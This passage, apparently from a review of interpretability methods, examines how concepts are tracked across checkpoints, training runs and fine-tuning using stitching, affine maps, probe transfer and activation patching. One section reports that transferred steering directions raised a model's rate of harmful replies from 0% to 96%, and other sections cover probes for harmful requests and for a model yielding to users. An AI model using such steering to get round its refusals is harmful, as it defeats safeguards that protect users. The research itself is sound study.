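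They then replaced the sender with random noise, grouped into one cluster per class. When they stitched this into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the noise scored 97–100%, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs. The noise scored below 5% at the first two positions tested, so not every stitch succeeds.

Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked mainly because the sender's activations were already well clustered. The stitching layer only has to move each cluster to where the receiver maps it to the right label. It can also be trained to move clusters to the wrong places. When the researchers stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch with every label shifted by one, the stitched network classified images of 7 as 8.

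These experiments, unlike those of Bansal and colleagues, gave the stitch a different task from the receiver's. Still, the label-shift result is a serious problem for tracking concepts. A stitch that turns the early checkpoint's "question" into the final model's "French" could have a low penalty if that mapping fits the training labels. Compatible layers also need not be at the same depth. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports high accuracy when stitching from later layers into much earlier ones.

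One remedy is to fit the map to the receiver's activations instead of the correct answers, then test it in the receiver. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing outputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) changes stitching to account for the differences between inputs that do not affect each model, and reports that this substantially reduces the problem.

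Another safeguard is to stitch in both directions, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) requires before calling two representations functionally similar. Mapping early activations into the final model tests whether the early checkpoint had the information the final model needs, while mapping final activations into the early checkpoint tests whether the final model kept the information the early checkpoint needed.

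### Early components in the final model

Bernas and colleagues applied an alignment map to language-model checkpoints, using the same seven models, blocks, decompositions and sets of texts as in their mask experiments. The procedure for each early checkpoint (the source) has four steps:

1. Split the block's outputs into components separately at the source and at the final checkpoint. Each text then has two lists of component amounts, the source codes and the final codes.
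2. Fit an affine map A that turns source codes into final codes.
3. Choose a gate z for each source code. The gates minimise the error in rebuilding the final activation, plus the mismatch between mapped and final codes, plus the usual sparsity penalty.
4. Combine the mapped codes with the final model's dictionary V and constant b, and insert the result in the final model.

The inserted activation is

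ĥ = b + V A(z × source codes)

Across the seven models, the gates kept a median of 28.6% of capacity. The median relative KL was 0.093, the median drop in accuracy was 2.68 percentage points, and the median normalised reconstruction error was 1.006. Relative KL ranged from 0.006 in EuroBERT-210M to 0.169 in Pythia-70M. The predictions were therefore preserved fairly well in most models, but this does not by itself show that the early checkpoints already had much of what the final models use.

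The reconstruction error makes that doubtful. Always inserting the final block's average output would give an error of 1, and the map did much worse in ModernCamemBERT, with an error of 1.785. The map therefore did not rebuild the final activations. The mapped activations could still carry information, since a correct pattern with a wrong constant added would also score badly.

The age of the source also made little difference. Between the earliest source and the next-to-last one (steps 1,000 and 124,000 for Pythia-160M), the median change in log₁₀ KL was −0.016, a reduction in KL of less than 4%. If the test measured how many of the final model's concepts a checkpoint has, the additional training should have reduced KL more.

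### Mapping the final model onto itself

The last source in each series is the final checkpoint, so the map only has to reproduce the codes it is given. This makes it a positive control, because the final model has its own concepts. With SVD and ICA, the KL divergence was lower for the final checkpoint than for the earliest one in all seven models. With NMF it was lower in only two models, and with SemiNMF in only one. In most models, NMF and SemiNMF therefore made the earliest checkpoint seem more compatible with the final model than the final model itself, so their results can't be used to measure continuity.

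SVD and ICA pass this check, but it is an easy one because their improvement could come mostly from the last step, when the source becomes the target. The −0.016 figure doesn't show whether it does, because it pools all four decompositions, and losses with the other two could offset gradual gains with SVD and ICA.

The way Bernas and colleagues fitted the map may explain some of the failures. They compared codes after applying softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

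share of code i = e^(code i) / Σⱼ e^(code j)

Adding the same constant to every code leaves the shares unchanged. Suppose the final codes for a text are (2, 1, 0) and the map produces (5, 4, 3). Both give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the fit looks perfect. But if the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the inserted activation has a squared error of 27, while the correct one has a squared length of only 5, not counting the constant b. The gates can repair only part of this error, because they reduce the source codes before the map and can't change the constant that the map adds afterwards.

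Softmax can also hide small codes. For codes of 20, 3 and 1, it gives the first a share above 0.9999999. A map that gets the first code right and the other two badly wrong would look almost perfect, even if one of the small codes represented the concept of interest.

### Continuity or flexibility

For OLMo-1B, which has 1,025 components, the map contains about 1.05 million fitted numbers, or 1,026 for each final code, and there are only about 8,000 texts to fit them on. An ordinary linear regression of that size would explain about 13% of the variance in pure noise on the texts used to fit it. But fitting noise doesn't help on new texts, which Bernas and colleagues used to measure the final effects. The map is flexible in a more important way, because it can build final codes from any information that the source preserves, including the identity of the words.

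Yet flexibility doesn't fully explain the results either, since a flexible map that worked well would have rebuilt the final activations. A third explanation, as with the masks, is that the final model's predictions barely depend on these blocks. The results for Pythia-410M point this way:

| Decomposition | Source capacity kept | Relative KL |
|---|---|---|
| SVD | 20.8% | 0.045 |
| ICA | 46.6% | 0.027 |
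| NMF | 0.0% | 0.035 |
| SemiNMF | 34.2% | 0.026 |

With NMF, the typical mask let through less than 0.05% of the source codes' capacity, so the inserted activation was probably almost the same for every text. The NMF transfer still disturbed the predictions less than the SVD transfer did. A low KL divergence in this model therefore doesn't require any concepts from the early checkpoint.

In ModernCamemBERT, the transfer probably did more harm than inserting a constant would have. The median relative KL was 0.041 with transferred ICA components, compared with 0.006 for the near-empty ICA masks described earlier, which come close to inserting a constant. The comparison is imperfect because 0.006 is a median over all checkpoints, while the transfer was tested only in the final one. But the damage from the prediction masks only about doubled over that model's training, too little to explain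 a sevenfold gap.

Bernas and colleagues present the transfer test as measuring how well early codes can rebuild later activations, and don't claim that individual concepts persist. I think most of these results don't support even that more modest reading. The blocks' weak effect on the predictions explains the low KL better than continuity or a successful map does. SVD and ICA may still have carried some information from the early checkpoints, and controls could show how much.

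### Controls that would decide

**Shuffled pairs.** The researcher matches each early activation with the final activation for a different text, then refits the map. Whatever success remains can't depend on what the early checkpoint computed for that text. After K shuffles, Gröger and colleagues calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real pairs) / (K + 1)

With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. If the researcher chose the best of several layers, they have to repeat that choice for every shuffle. This control is easy to pass, because two networks given the same text will nearly always score higher than shuffled pairs, even if one of the networks is untrained.

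Fitting the same map from the untrained model (step 0) to the final model shows how much the map can reconstruct from the input words and random weights alone. Only an early checkpoint's improvement over this baseline can be attributed to its training. Bernas and colleagues did not include this baseline in their study.

**Mean replacement.** As with the masks, the researcher can report the share of the gap to the best constant that the map recovers. If the gap is tiny, the layer is poorly suited to the test.

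If a rotation maps the early checkpoint onto the final model nearly as well as an affine map does, the checkpoint's concepts are already arranged much as they are in the final model. If only the affine map works, the information may be present in a different form. A rotation fits the high-variance directions best, so it can map a low-variance concept to the wrong direction even when that concept persists in the final model.

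A researcher can test the map one concept at a time by training a probe for each concept on the final model's real activations, freezing it, and applying it to mapped activations from new texts. This test detects the missing sarcasm in the earlier example, which did not show up in the overall scores. The new texts need to include sentence types that were not used to fit the map. A stricter version fits the map without any texts that contain the concept. If the probe still detects the concept in the mapped activations, the map can't have learned a special rule for it. Failure is less informative, because the remaining texts may not determine where the map should send the concept's direction.

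### A worked example

Suppose a researcher maps step 4,000 of a model onto its final checkpoint at one layer, where the activations have 768 entries. The researcher fits the maps on 8,000 texts and tests them on 3,000 others. The last three columns of this invented table give the AUC of frozen probes from the final model. The gap recovered uses the best constant as its baseline.

| Source and map | KL | Gap recovered | Plural subject | French | Sarcasm |
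|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step 4,000, affine, shuffled pairs | 0.52 | −4% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Step 0, affine | 0.30 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Step 4,000, affine | 0.10 | 80% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Step 4,000, rotation | 0.20 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Final checkpoint, affine | 0.00 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The fourth test recovers 80%, but an untrained source already recovers 40%, so only the other 40 points can be credited to the first 4,000 steps of training. On its own, the fourth test could wrongly suggest that 80% of what the final model uses was in place by step 4,000. The first two rows support part of that reading. They show that the layer matters, because substituting the best constant does real damage, and that the map depends on having the right pairs.

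The conclusion differs for each of the three concepts. Sarcasm scores 0.63, about the same as with the untrained source and far below the final model's 0.94. Although the overall figure is 80%, the early checkpoint doesn't yet encode sarcasm in a form that a linear map can recover.

French scores 0.98, but it also scores 0.97 with the untrained source. Because French words differ from English words, the affine map can send them to the final model's French direction whether or not the early checkpoint groups them together. This test therefore doesn't show when the concept formed. Testing on French words that never appeared in the fitting texts would help, because the map couldn't have learned where to send each one.

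The plural-subject result is much more convincing. The score rises from 0.60 with the untrained source to 0.97 at step 4,000, and a rotation alone scores nearly as high. The early checkpoint therefore encodes whether the subject is plural, and this encoding is positioned relative to other directions much as it is in the final model. It's reasonable to say the concept persisted, although its direction may have rotated.

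To check that the final model can use the early version, the researcher could run the final model on "The key to the cabinet" and insert the mapped early activation from "The keys to the cabinet". Suppose this changes the preferred verb from "is" to "are" in 85% of such pairs, compared with 10% when the activation comes from an untrained model. This would show that the final model's later layers can use what the step-4,000 model had encoded. Testing whether the step-4,000 model also used this information requires a separate experiment that removes the concept at that checkpoint.

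## Matching concepts between separate training runs

Neighbouring checkpoints of one run share a history, so entry 17 of an activation usually plays a similar role in both. But if two runs start from different random weights, entry 17 in one model may correspond to entry 203 in the other, with the opposite sign, even if both models encode the same concepts.

### Why an entry's position has no shared meaning

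Swapping the two inner units of the small French network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change its output on any text. The entries of a transformer's residual stream can also be reordered without changing the output if every matrix that reads or writes them is changed to match.

Whether signs can also flip depends on normalisation, the step that rescales an activation before a layer uses it. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which computes

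new hᵢ = γᵢ × hᵢ / √(average of h²)

where γᵢ is a learned gain for entry i. Flipping the sign of h₁ leaves the average of the squares unchanged, so only the new h₁ flips, and flipped weights in the next matrix cancel the change. A model with d entries therefore has d! × 2ᵈ equivalent versions (d! orders and 2ᵈ patterns of signs).

Pythia and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them. Changing (3, 1, −1) to (−3, 1, −1) moves that average from 1 to −1, so subtracting it changes the other two entries as well. LayerNorm models allow reordering the entries and flipping all their signs together, but not flipping signs individually.

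*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that an RMSNorm model allows no rotations or reflections other than signed permutations, as long as no two entries have identical gains. Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights would allow any rotation.

### Matching entries and their signs

Ignoring the signs can ruin a match. If an entry's true partner has the opposite sign, their correlation is strongly negative, so an algorithm that maximizes correlation won't pair them. Sweeney reordered the entries of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and flipped some of the signs at random. Matching by correlation recovered about half of the original order, while matching by the absolute value of the correlation and then reading off the sign recovered all of it.

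Real training runs are much harder to match. Sweeney compared Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, and two versions of TinyLlama, treating each pair as separate pretraining runs. Few entries kept the same partner and sign across several kinds of text:

| Pair | Stable entries |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 of 896 (3.1%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 of 1,536 (1.0%) |
| TinyLlama, old and v1.1 | 10 of 2,048 (0.5%) |

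For the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, the best reordering of all the entries, with sign flips allowed, predicted new activations worse than their average would (R² = −0.72). A general linear map reached an R² of 0.47. The two models therefore share a good deal of information, but their individual entries don't match one to one.

Sweeney checked the signs by pushing a stable entry in one model and its partner in the other, then correlating the changes in the two models' output scores. For the ten pairs with opposite signs in the smallest Qwen models, the correlation was +0.185 with the fitted sign and −0.010 without it. The signs are probably real, but with a correlation below 0.2, even the best-matched entries have only loosely similar effects.

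These model pairs differ in more than their seed. In a cleaner test, Sweeney trained two 10-million-parameter models on the same data from different seeds and averaged their weights in various proportions. At the worst mixture, the loss was 1.68 higher than expected from the two models' own losses. Reordering one model's entries before averaging reduced this excess to 0.66, and flipping signs as well reduced it to 0.42. These relabellings explain much, but not all, of the difference between the two small models.

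Sweeney's steering tests across runs don't settle whether steering directions transfer between independent models, because the models tested had a common ancestor. In one test, Sweeney relabelled fine-tuned copies of the same base model, recorded each relabelling, and then moved sentiment directions between the copies. Another test moved them between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the maths model trained from it. From base to maths model, the effect was 1.18 with the direction unchanged, 1.14 with a signed reordering and 1.34 with a rotation. From maths model to base, the unchanged direction worked best. This is what one would expect if the maths model had inherited its entries from the base model.

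Chaining matches through intermediate checkpoints has a similar limit. Sweeney fine-tuned relabelled copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,500 steps. Matching every second step and combining the results recovered 91% of the entries between runs, compared with 60% for matching the final models directly. On Llama-3.2-1B, the chain did slightly worse than direct matching (67% against 70%), and in its worst run, two bad links out of 750 left 0.3% of the entries correct. Keeping the relabelling recorded at the start recovered 100% every time, but independent runs have no such record.

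### The same time or the same direction

Suppose two runs both begin to encode French at step 2,000, one in unit a and the other in unit b. The cosine similarity between the two directions is zero, even though the onsets match. A researcher can compare onsets just by training new probes in each run, but needs a map between the runs before comparing directions.

Van der Wal and colleagues made the first comparison much easier with *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 45 additional Pythia runs that brings five model sizes to ten seeds each and also varies the order of the training data. They compared task performance, activations and weights, and concluded that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This fits the crosscoder results of Ge and colleagues, who found the same broad pattern of early and late features in two other runs of Pythia-160M.

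Even if training is broadly stable across seeds, a particular concept may not become useful at a similar step in every run. Suppose sentiment becomes useful 1,000 steps before sarcasm in one run. If sentiment comes first in all ten seeds, the order is well supported, but if it comes first in only six, the order in the original run was probably luck. Researchers should compare the two steps within each run, because a seed that delays one concept may delay both.

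The predictions of models trained from different random seeds also converge and diverge at particular stages of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between such models and found four phases: nearly uniform predictions, sharp convergence, sharp divergence and slow reconvergence. Reconvergence was faster in larger models and never happened in smaller ones. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", than for rare tokens and content words.

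The seeds may agree early on because they all first learn the same word frequencies, as Ge and colleagues suggest for Pythia. They later diverge, so two runs can go through the same phases while making quite different predictions, which is a reason for caution when dating concepts. However, these measurements only compare outputs, and two models can make identical predictions with their internal directions arranged differently.

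### How probes and steering directions cross a map

To carry a direction from model A to model B, researchers can use an affine map like those fitted between checkpoints:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering direction δ is a displacement, something added to an activation. Moving h_A by δ changes the right-hand side to

M(h_A + δ) + b = (M h_A + b) + Mδ

so the matching displacement in B is Mδ. The constant b drops out.

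A probe w turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. To use it in B, the researcher has to bring B's activation back to A with a reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. The score becomes

w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

Nᵀ is the transpose of N, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The probe to use in B is therefore Nᵀw.

A two-by-two example shows why the rules matter. Suppose A's activation is (f, q), where f measures French and q measures whether the text is a question. Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that B's activation is (f + q, q). The reverse map N then has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). In A, the vector (1, 0) serves both to steer towards French and to detect it. In B, the two uses need different vectors:

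| Use in B | Rule applied | Vector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards French | Forward map (correct) | (1, 0) | French rises by 1, question unchanged |
| Steer towards French | Transpose of reverse map | (1, −1) | French rises by 2, question falls by 1 |
| Detect French | Transpose of reverse map (correct) | (1, −1) | Score = f |
| Detect French | Forward map | (1, 0) | Score = f + q |

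With the wrong rule, the French probe also responds to questions. For a rotation or a signed reordering, the reverse map is the transpose of the forward one, so both rules give the same vector.

### Probes transfer more reliably than steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied each rule to its own kind of direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They first tested a series of directions within each model, ranging from a probe that corrects for noise to the plain difference of means. For a fair comparison, they chose steering strengths that changed predictions on neutral text by the same KL divergence.

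The direction that worked best as a probe was never the best one for steering. For truthfulness, it changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, but directions between the two steered 27–56% better. The in-between directions' advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering tests used matching texts.

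They then fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts and moved both kinds of direction between models. With six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, there were 12 cases:

| | Share of the target model's own result |
|---|---|
| Transferred probe (AUC above chance) | 81–91% |
| Transferred difference of means (steering effect) | 44–93% |

The probe kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 cases. But nine cases were inconclusive under the categories Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, and they describe the result as a tendency.

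Part of the gap arises because AUC cannot exceed 1. If AUC falls from 0.97 to 0.91, the probe keeps 87% of its advantage over chance but only about 71% of the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. On that stricter scale, the transferred probes kept 65–79%, and they still beat steering in nine of the 12 cases.

A steering direction may also fail to transfer because the map is poor, rather than because the models really differ. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts used to test the concepts.

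### Why a better fit can carry a probe less well

A map that predicts activations more accurately doesn't necessarily transfer probes better. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested this on 30 ordered pairs of models from four families. They fitted maps on neutral sentences from a question-answering dataset, then used the maps to transfer probes for harmful requests, preferred answers, truthfulness and difficult maths problems.

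With 20,000 sentences, the flexible maps explained 58–66% of the variance in held-out activations, compared with 41% for a rotation with one overall scaling factor. Yet the rotation transferred probes best, with an average AUC of about 0.89. It also transferred them best with 600 sentences.

A flexible linear map fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, shrinks directions in which the activations vary little. Suppose that activations on neutral text have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the penalty is 10. The fit multiplies the first direction by 100/110 = 0.91 and the second by 1/11 = 0.09, so a probe that weighted both equally now weights the first ten times as heavily. Reconstruction error barely increases, because almost all the variance is in the first direction, but the concept may depend on the second.

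Alpman and Altun measured this effect directly. In neutral text, the quarter of directions with the most variance held 97% of the total variance, but 40% of the maths probe's squared length lay outside those directions. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most. Sadeghi and Becker also used ridge regression, so the same shrinkage could explain some of their steering losses.

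The scores also depend on the type of probe. On the first 12 pairs, difference-of-means probes scored 0.97 for unsafe prompts and 0.78 for maths, compared with 0.91 and 0.70 for logistic probes. Logistic probes rely more on low-variance directions, which match less well between models. Difference-of-means probes can therefore be safer to transfer, even though another direction detects the concept better within one model.

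A successful transfer doesn't show that two models use the same direction. On the maths task, the rotated probe kept about 95% of the target probe's advantage over chance, but the cosine similarity between the two probes was only about 0.13. That is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in these models, but the probes are still 83 degrees apart.

Probes for labels that depend on a model's behaviour transferred worse. In one task, probes predicted whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of difference-of-means probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and that of logistic probes from 0.82 to 0.62. On prompts where the user pushed back on the model's answer, nearly all of the difference-of-means probes' drop in AUC came from the source and target models giving in on different prompts.

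These results cover only monitoring. Alpman and Altun left out interventions because their preliminary attempts to write mapped activations or weights back into a model failed the criteria they had set beforehand.

### One layer can correspond to several

Most of these studies pair layers at the same relative depth, so layer 16 of a 32-layer model is matched with layer 24 of a 48-layer model. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that learns, for each layer of the target model, weights over all the source model's layers. The method blends the source layers using these weights and converts the result to the target's activations. The weights can change with the prompt.

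Across 42 ordered pairs of seven models, early layers mostly matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, but each target layer drew on a band of source layers. Keeping only the most heavily weighted source layer made the matches much worse. That result alone is weak evidence that matching requires several layers, since removing layers from a map designed to blend them would probably hurt it anyway.

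The blended map is better compared with a map trained from the start on one source layer per target layer. Between models of similar size, the blended map's output was closest to the correct prompt's activation 83% of the time, against 73% for the one-layer map. The advantage was smaller when Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes for detecting false answers, which had an AUC of 0.66–0.69 with the blended map and 0.65–0.66 with the one-layer map.

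The bands don't necessarily mean a concept is spread over several layers. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream's contents, so averaging them may just reduce noise.

### Earlier evidence for shared concept directions

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported more positive steering results in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. They moved directions for 11 concepts, including harmfulness, happiness and refusal, between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. A direction from Qwen2 raised Llama2's rate of harmful replies from 0% to 96%, the same rate as with Llama2's own direction.

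The paper reports that steering failed to beat the unsteered model in only 4 of 216 cases, but its main results table lists 108 cases, ten of which fall below the unsteered model. In all ten, the target model's own direction also failed, so these failures aren't evidence against the transfer.

The main problem is that each map was fitted on the same texts that define the concept. If there are fewer texts than activation dimensions, such a map can fit them perfectly and turn the source model's difference of means into the target model's own. Steering would then work even if the two models had nothing else in common.

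Huang and colleagues also fitted maps on texts about a different concept, which is a much better test. With these maps, 32–94% of replies were harmful, compared with 88–98% before and 0–4% for the unsteered models. In the table for this test, 22 of the 108 cases fall below the unsteered model. So some of the steering effect transfers through a map fitted on a different concept, but much less reliably than in the headline result.

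Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, started from a labelled dictionary instead of pairs of texts. They used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and mapped its features into GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models, using activations on 500,000 text sequences. A rotation again beat linear regression:

| Test | Rotation | Linear regression | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking texts by a feature (AUC) | 0.81–0.86 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.50 |
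| Finding a known Llama feature (average of 1/rank) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Steering several Llama layers (share of possible gain) | 85% | 7% | 2% |

A rank score of 0.97 means the right feature nearly always came first. The test used 454 features that had passed a reliability filter, so it gives little evidence about features with unclear meanings. The steering score takes the best result over several steering strengths and doesn't hold side effects equal, whereas Sadeghi and Becker did. Both choices make it easier for steering to succeed.

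### Whether models converge

These studies often cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, a concept in one run should have a counterpart in another, and a simple map should connect them.

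Probes can be transferred through maps fitted on neutral text, which supports a weak version of the hypothesis. The maps were fitted without the concept's labels, and word matching doesn't fully explain the transfer. On a test for harmful requests, transferred probes scored 0.95, while two classifiers that used only the text scored 0.76.

Stronger claims of convergence fit the evidence less well. After correcting for noise and the limits of a 600-sentence sample, Alpman and Altun found that the similarity between mapped and native difference-of-means directions was only 0.21–0.63 across four tasks, where 1 is full agreement. Sweeney found almost no stable matches between individual entries, but this isn't evidence against convergence, because two models can share an arrangement of concepts and still divide it differently among their entries.

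The convergence hypothesis also predicts a trend, but the transfer studies mostly compare finished models. Transfer between those models could succeed because they were trained on similar text or because they share structure that even untrained networks have. Fehlauer and colleagues do track models over training and find that larger ones reconverge faster, as the hypothesis predicts, but they compare only outputs. A more direct test would fit rotations between the ten seeds of each Pythia size at successive checkpoints, then measure whether probes and steering directions transfer better as training continues, with step 0 as the baseline.

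## Following concepts through fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so researchers can usually compare the two without fitting a map between them. Fine-tuning also usually changes the weights much less than pretraining does. But fine-tuning is meant to change the model's outputs, so a concept's effect on those outputs may change more than the concept itself.

How much a model changes internally during fine-tuning depends heavily on the method. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared activations on the same prompts before and after further training. Activations barely changed in models trained only by reinforcement learning (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on text written by a stronger one, lowered the similarity to between 0.79 and 0.96.

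### Reusing a base model's probe

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model, one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and one tuned by the developer for chat. The training prompts came from XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The new prompts for testing came from OR-Bench, a separate collection.

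| | Distilled models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the safe-to-unsafe direction | 30.5° to 35.1° | 17.1° to 33.6° |
| Change in the probe's AUC, XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in the probe's AUC, OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

A rotation of 30 degrees sounds large, but it costs a probe little. Let d′ be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, then

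AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. If both classes form round clouds of equal size, a rotation by an angle θ leaves cos θ of that distance. For 30 degrees this is 87%, so d′ falls to 1.81 and AUC only to 0.90.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the d′ that a new probe achieved, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes don't use. Directions for 38 unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt is long, rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation during distillation was not specific to harmfulness.

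Duan's frozen probes often did worse after light fine-tuning. The two studies used different models, concepts and training data, so it's safer to test whether a probe transfers than to assume it does.

The probes' scores can also shift while the AUC stays stable. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are benign, and the same probes flagged 38–68% when applied to the distilled models. The probes also responded partly to alarming language. On XSTest they scored 0.88–0.93, well above the 0.73 of a text-only classifier, but on OR-Bench they scored 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier.

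If a frozen probe's average score changes after fine-tuning, either the activations have changed or the probe no longer fits them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) separates these two effects by applying both old and new probes to both old and new models. Across 30 models, fine-tuning to play personas lowered the average truth-probe score by about 0.35 with the old probe and 0.29 with new ones, so most of the drop came from changes in the activations.

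### Where a changed answer comes from

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns those representations into an answer. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock used six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. For the models' answers, d′ measures how well the preference for "AI" over "human" separates the two kinds of text. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that the preference for "AI" was stronger on human texts than on AI texts.

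Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. But the models' answers were mostly near chance and sometimes clearly below it, and post-training lowered the answers' d′ by a further 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Simple word counts separated the texts about as well as the probes did, so the concept may be little more than style, but the models still had this information and didn't use it properly.

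Laubrock then swapped probes between each base model and its final version. For activations averaged over the text's own tokens, the swap lowered d′ by at most 0.15, averaged over the models. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the swap lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Many of the text probes had the highest measurable score, which can hide a loss. But on the short chats, where the probes scored below that maximum, the largest loss was only 0.16.

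Probes can't show which of these changes affects the answer, so Laubrock exchanged activations between checkpoints:

1. Run one checkpoint (the donor) on a prompt and store its residual stream after a chosen layer.
2. Run the other checkpoint (the recipient) on the same prompt, up to the same layer.
3. Overwrite the recipient's activations with the donor's, either at the text's tokens or at the tokens after it, which hold the question and the cue for the answer.
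4. Let the recipient finish, and measure the d′ of its answers.

If the recipient now answers like the donor, the difference between the checkpoints is present at those tokens by that layer. These are the results for textbook summaries after layer 16 of 32. "Tuned" means after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The ranges for OLMo 2 cover exchanges at 12 layers.

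| Recipient | d′ alone | With donor's text tokens | With donor's later tokens | Donor's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| Apertus, tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2, tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

Exchanging the text's activations had almost no effect, while exchanging the later ones transferred the whole difference between the models. In the first row, the effect was much larger than that difference, so a hybrid can behave unlike either of the two models it combines.

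Fine-tuning did change the text's representation in the lower layers of Apertus. Putting the tuned model's text activations into those layers of the base model moved its result 22–46% of the way towards the tuned model's. This exchange doesn't locate the computation that fine-tuning changed, because attention has already carried information from the text to later tokens by layer 16. When Laubrock joined the first eight layers of the tuned Apertus to the upper layers of the base model, d′ fell to −0.50, so the early layers' weights matter too.

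Post-training also improved the models' judgments of whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are true. Probes on the base models already separated true from false statements perfectly, but the models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, where the maximum was 4.54. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54.

In Apertus, most of this improvement came from the tokens after the statement. In OLMo 2, inserting the tuned model's activations for the statement itself at layer 12 gave the base model 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement. The perfect probe scores could not show this change, but it appeared in a harder test, where a probe trained on plain statements and applied to negated ones had a d′ of −1.28 in the base model and +0.69 after fine-tuning.

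To test the role of the training data, Laubrock fine-tuned the base OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news text. Adding the judgments raised d′ on the newspaper segments from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it on the chats from 0.04 to −0.58. Answers on the chats now correlated with the output of a probe for AI-written news that Laubrock had fitted on the base model, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Probes on the text's tokens hardly changed. A small amount of data had taught the model to use a concept it already represented, even on texts where that concept is misleading. The ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline in the official OLMo 2, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

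### How early a usable direction exists

Olmo 3's checkpoints let researchers look for the chat model's directions much earlier in training. In 2026, researchers followed directions for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and financial crime, through 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter version. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15.

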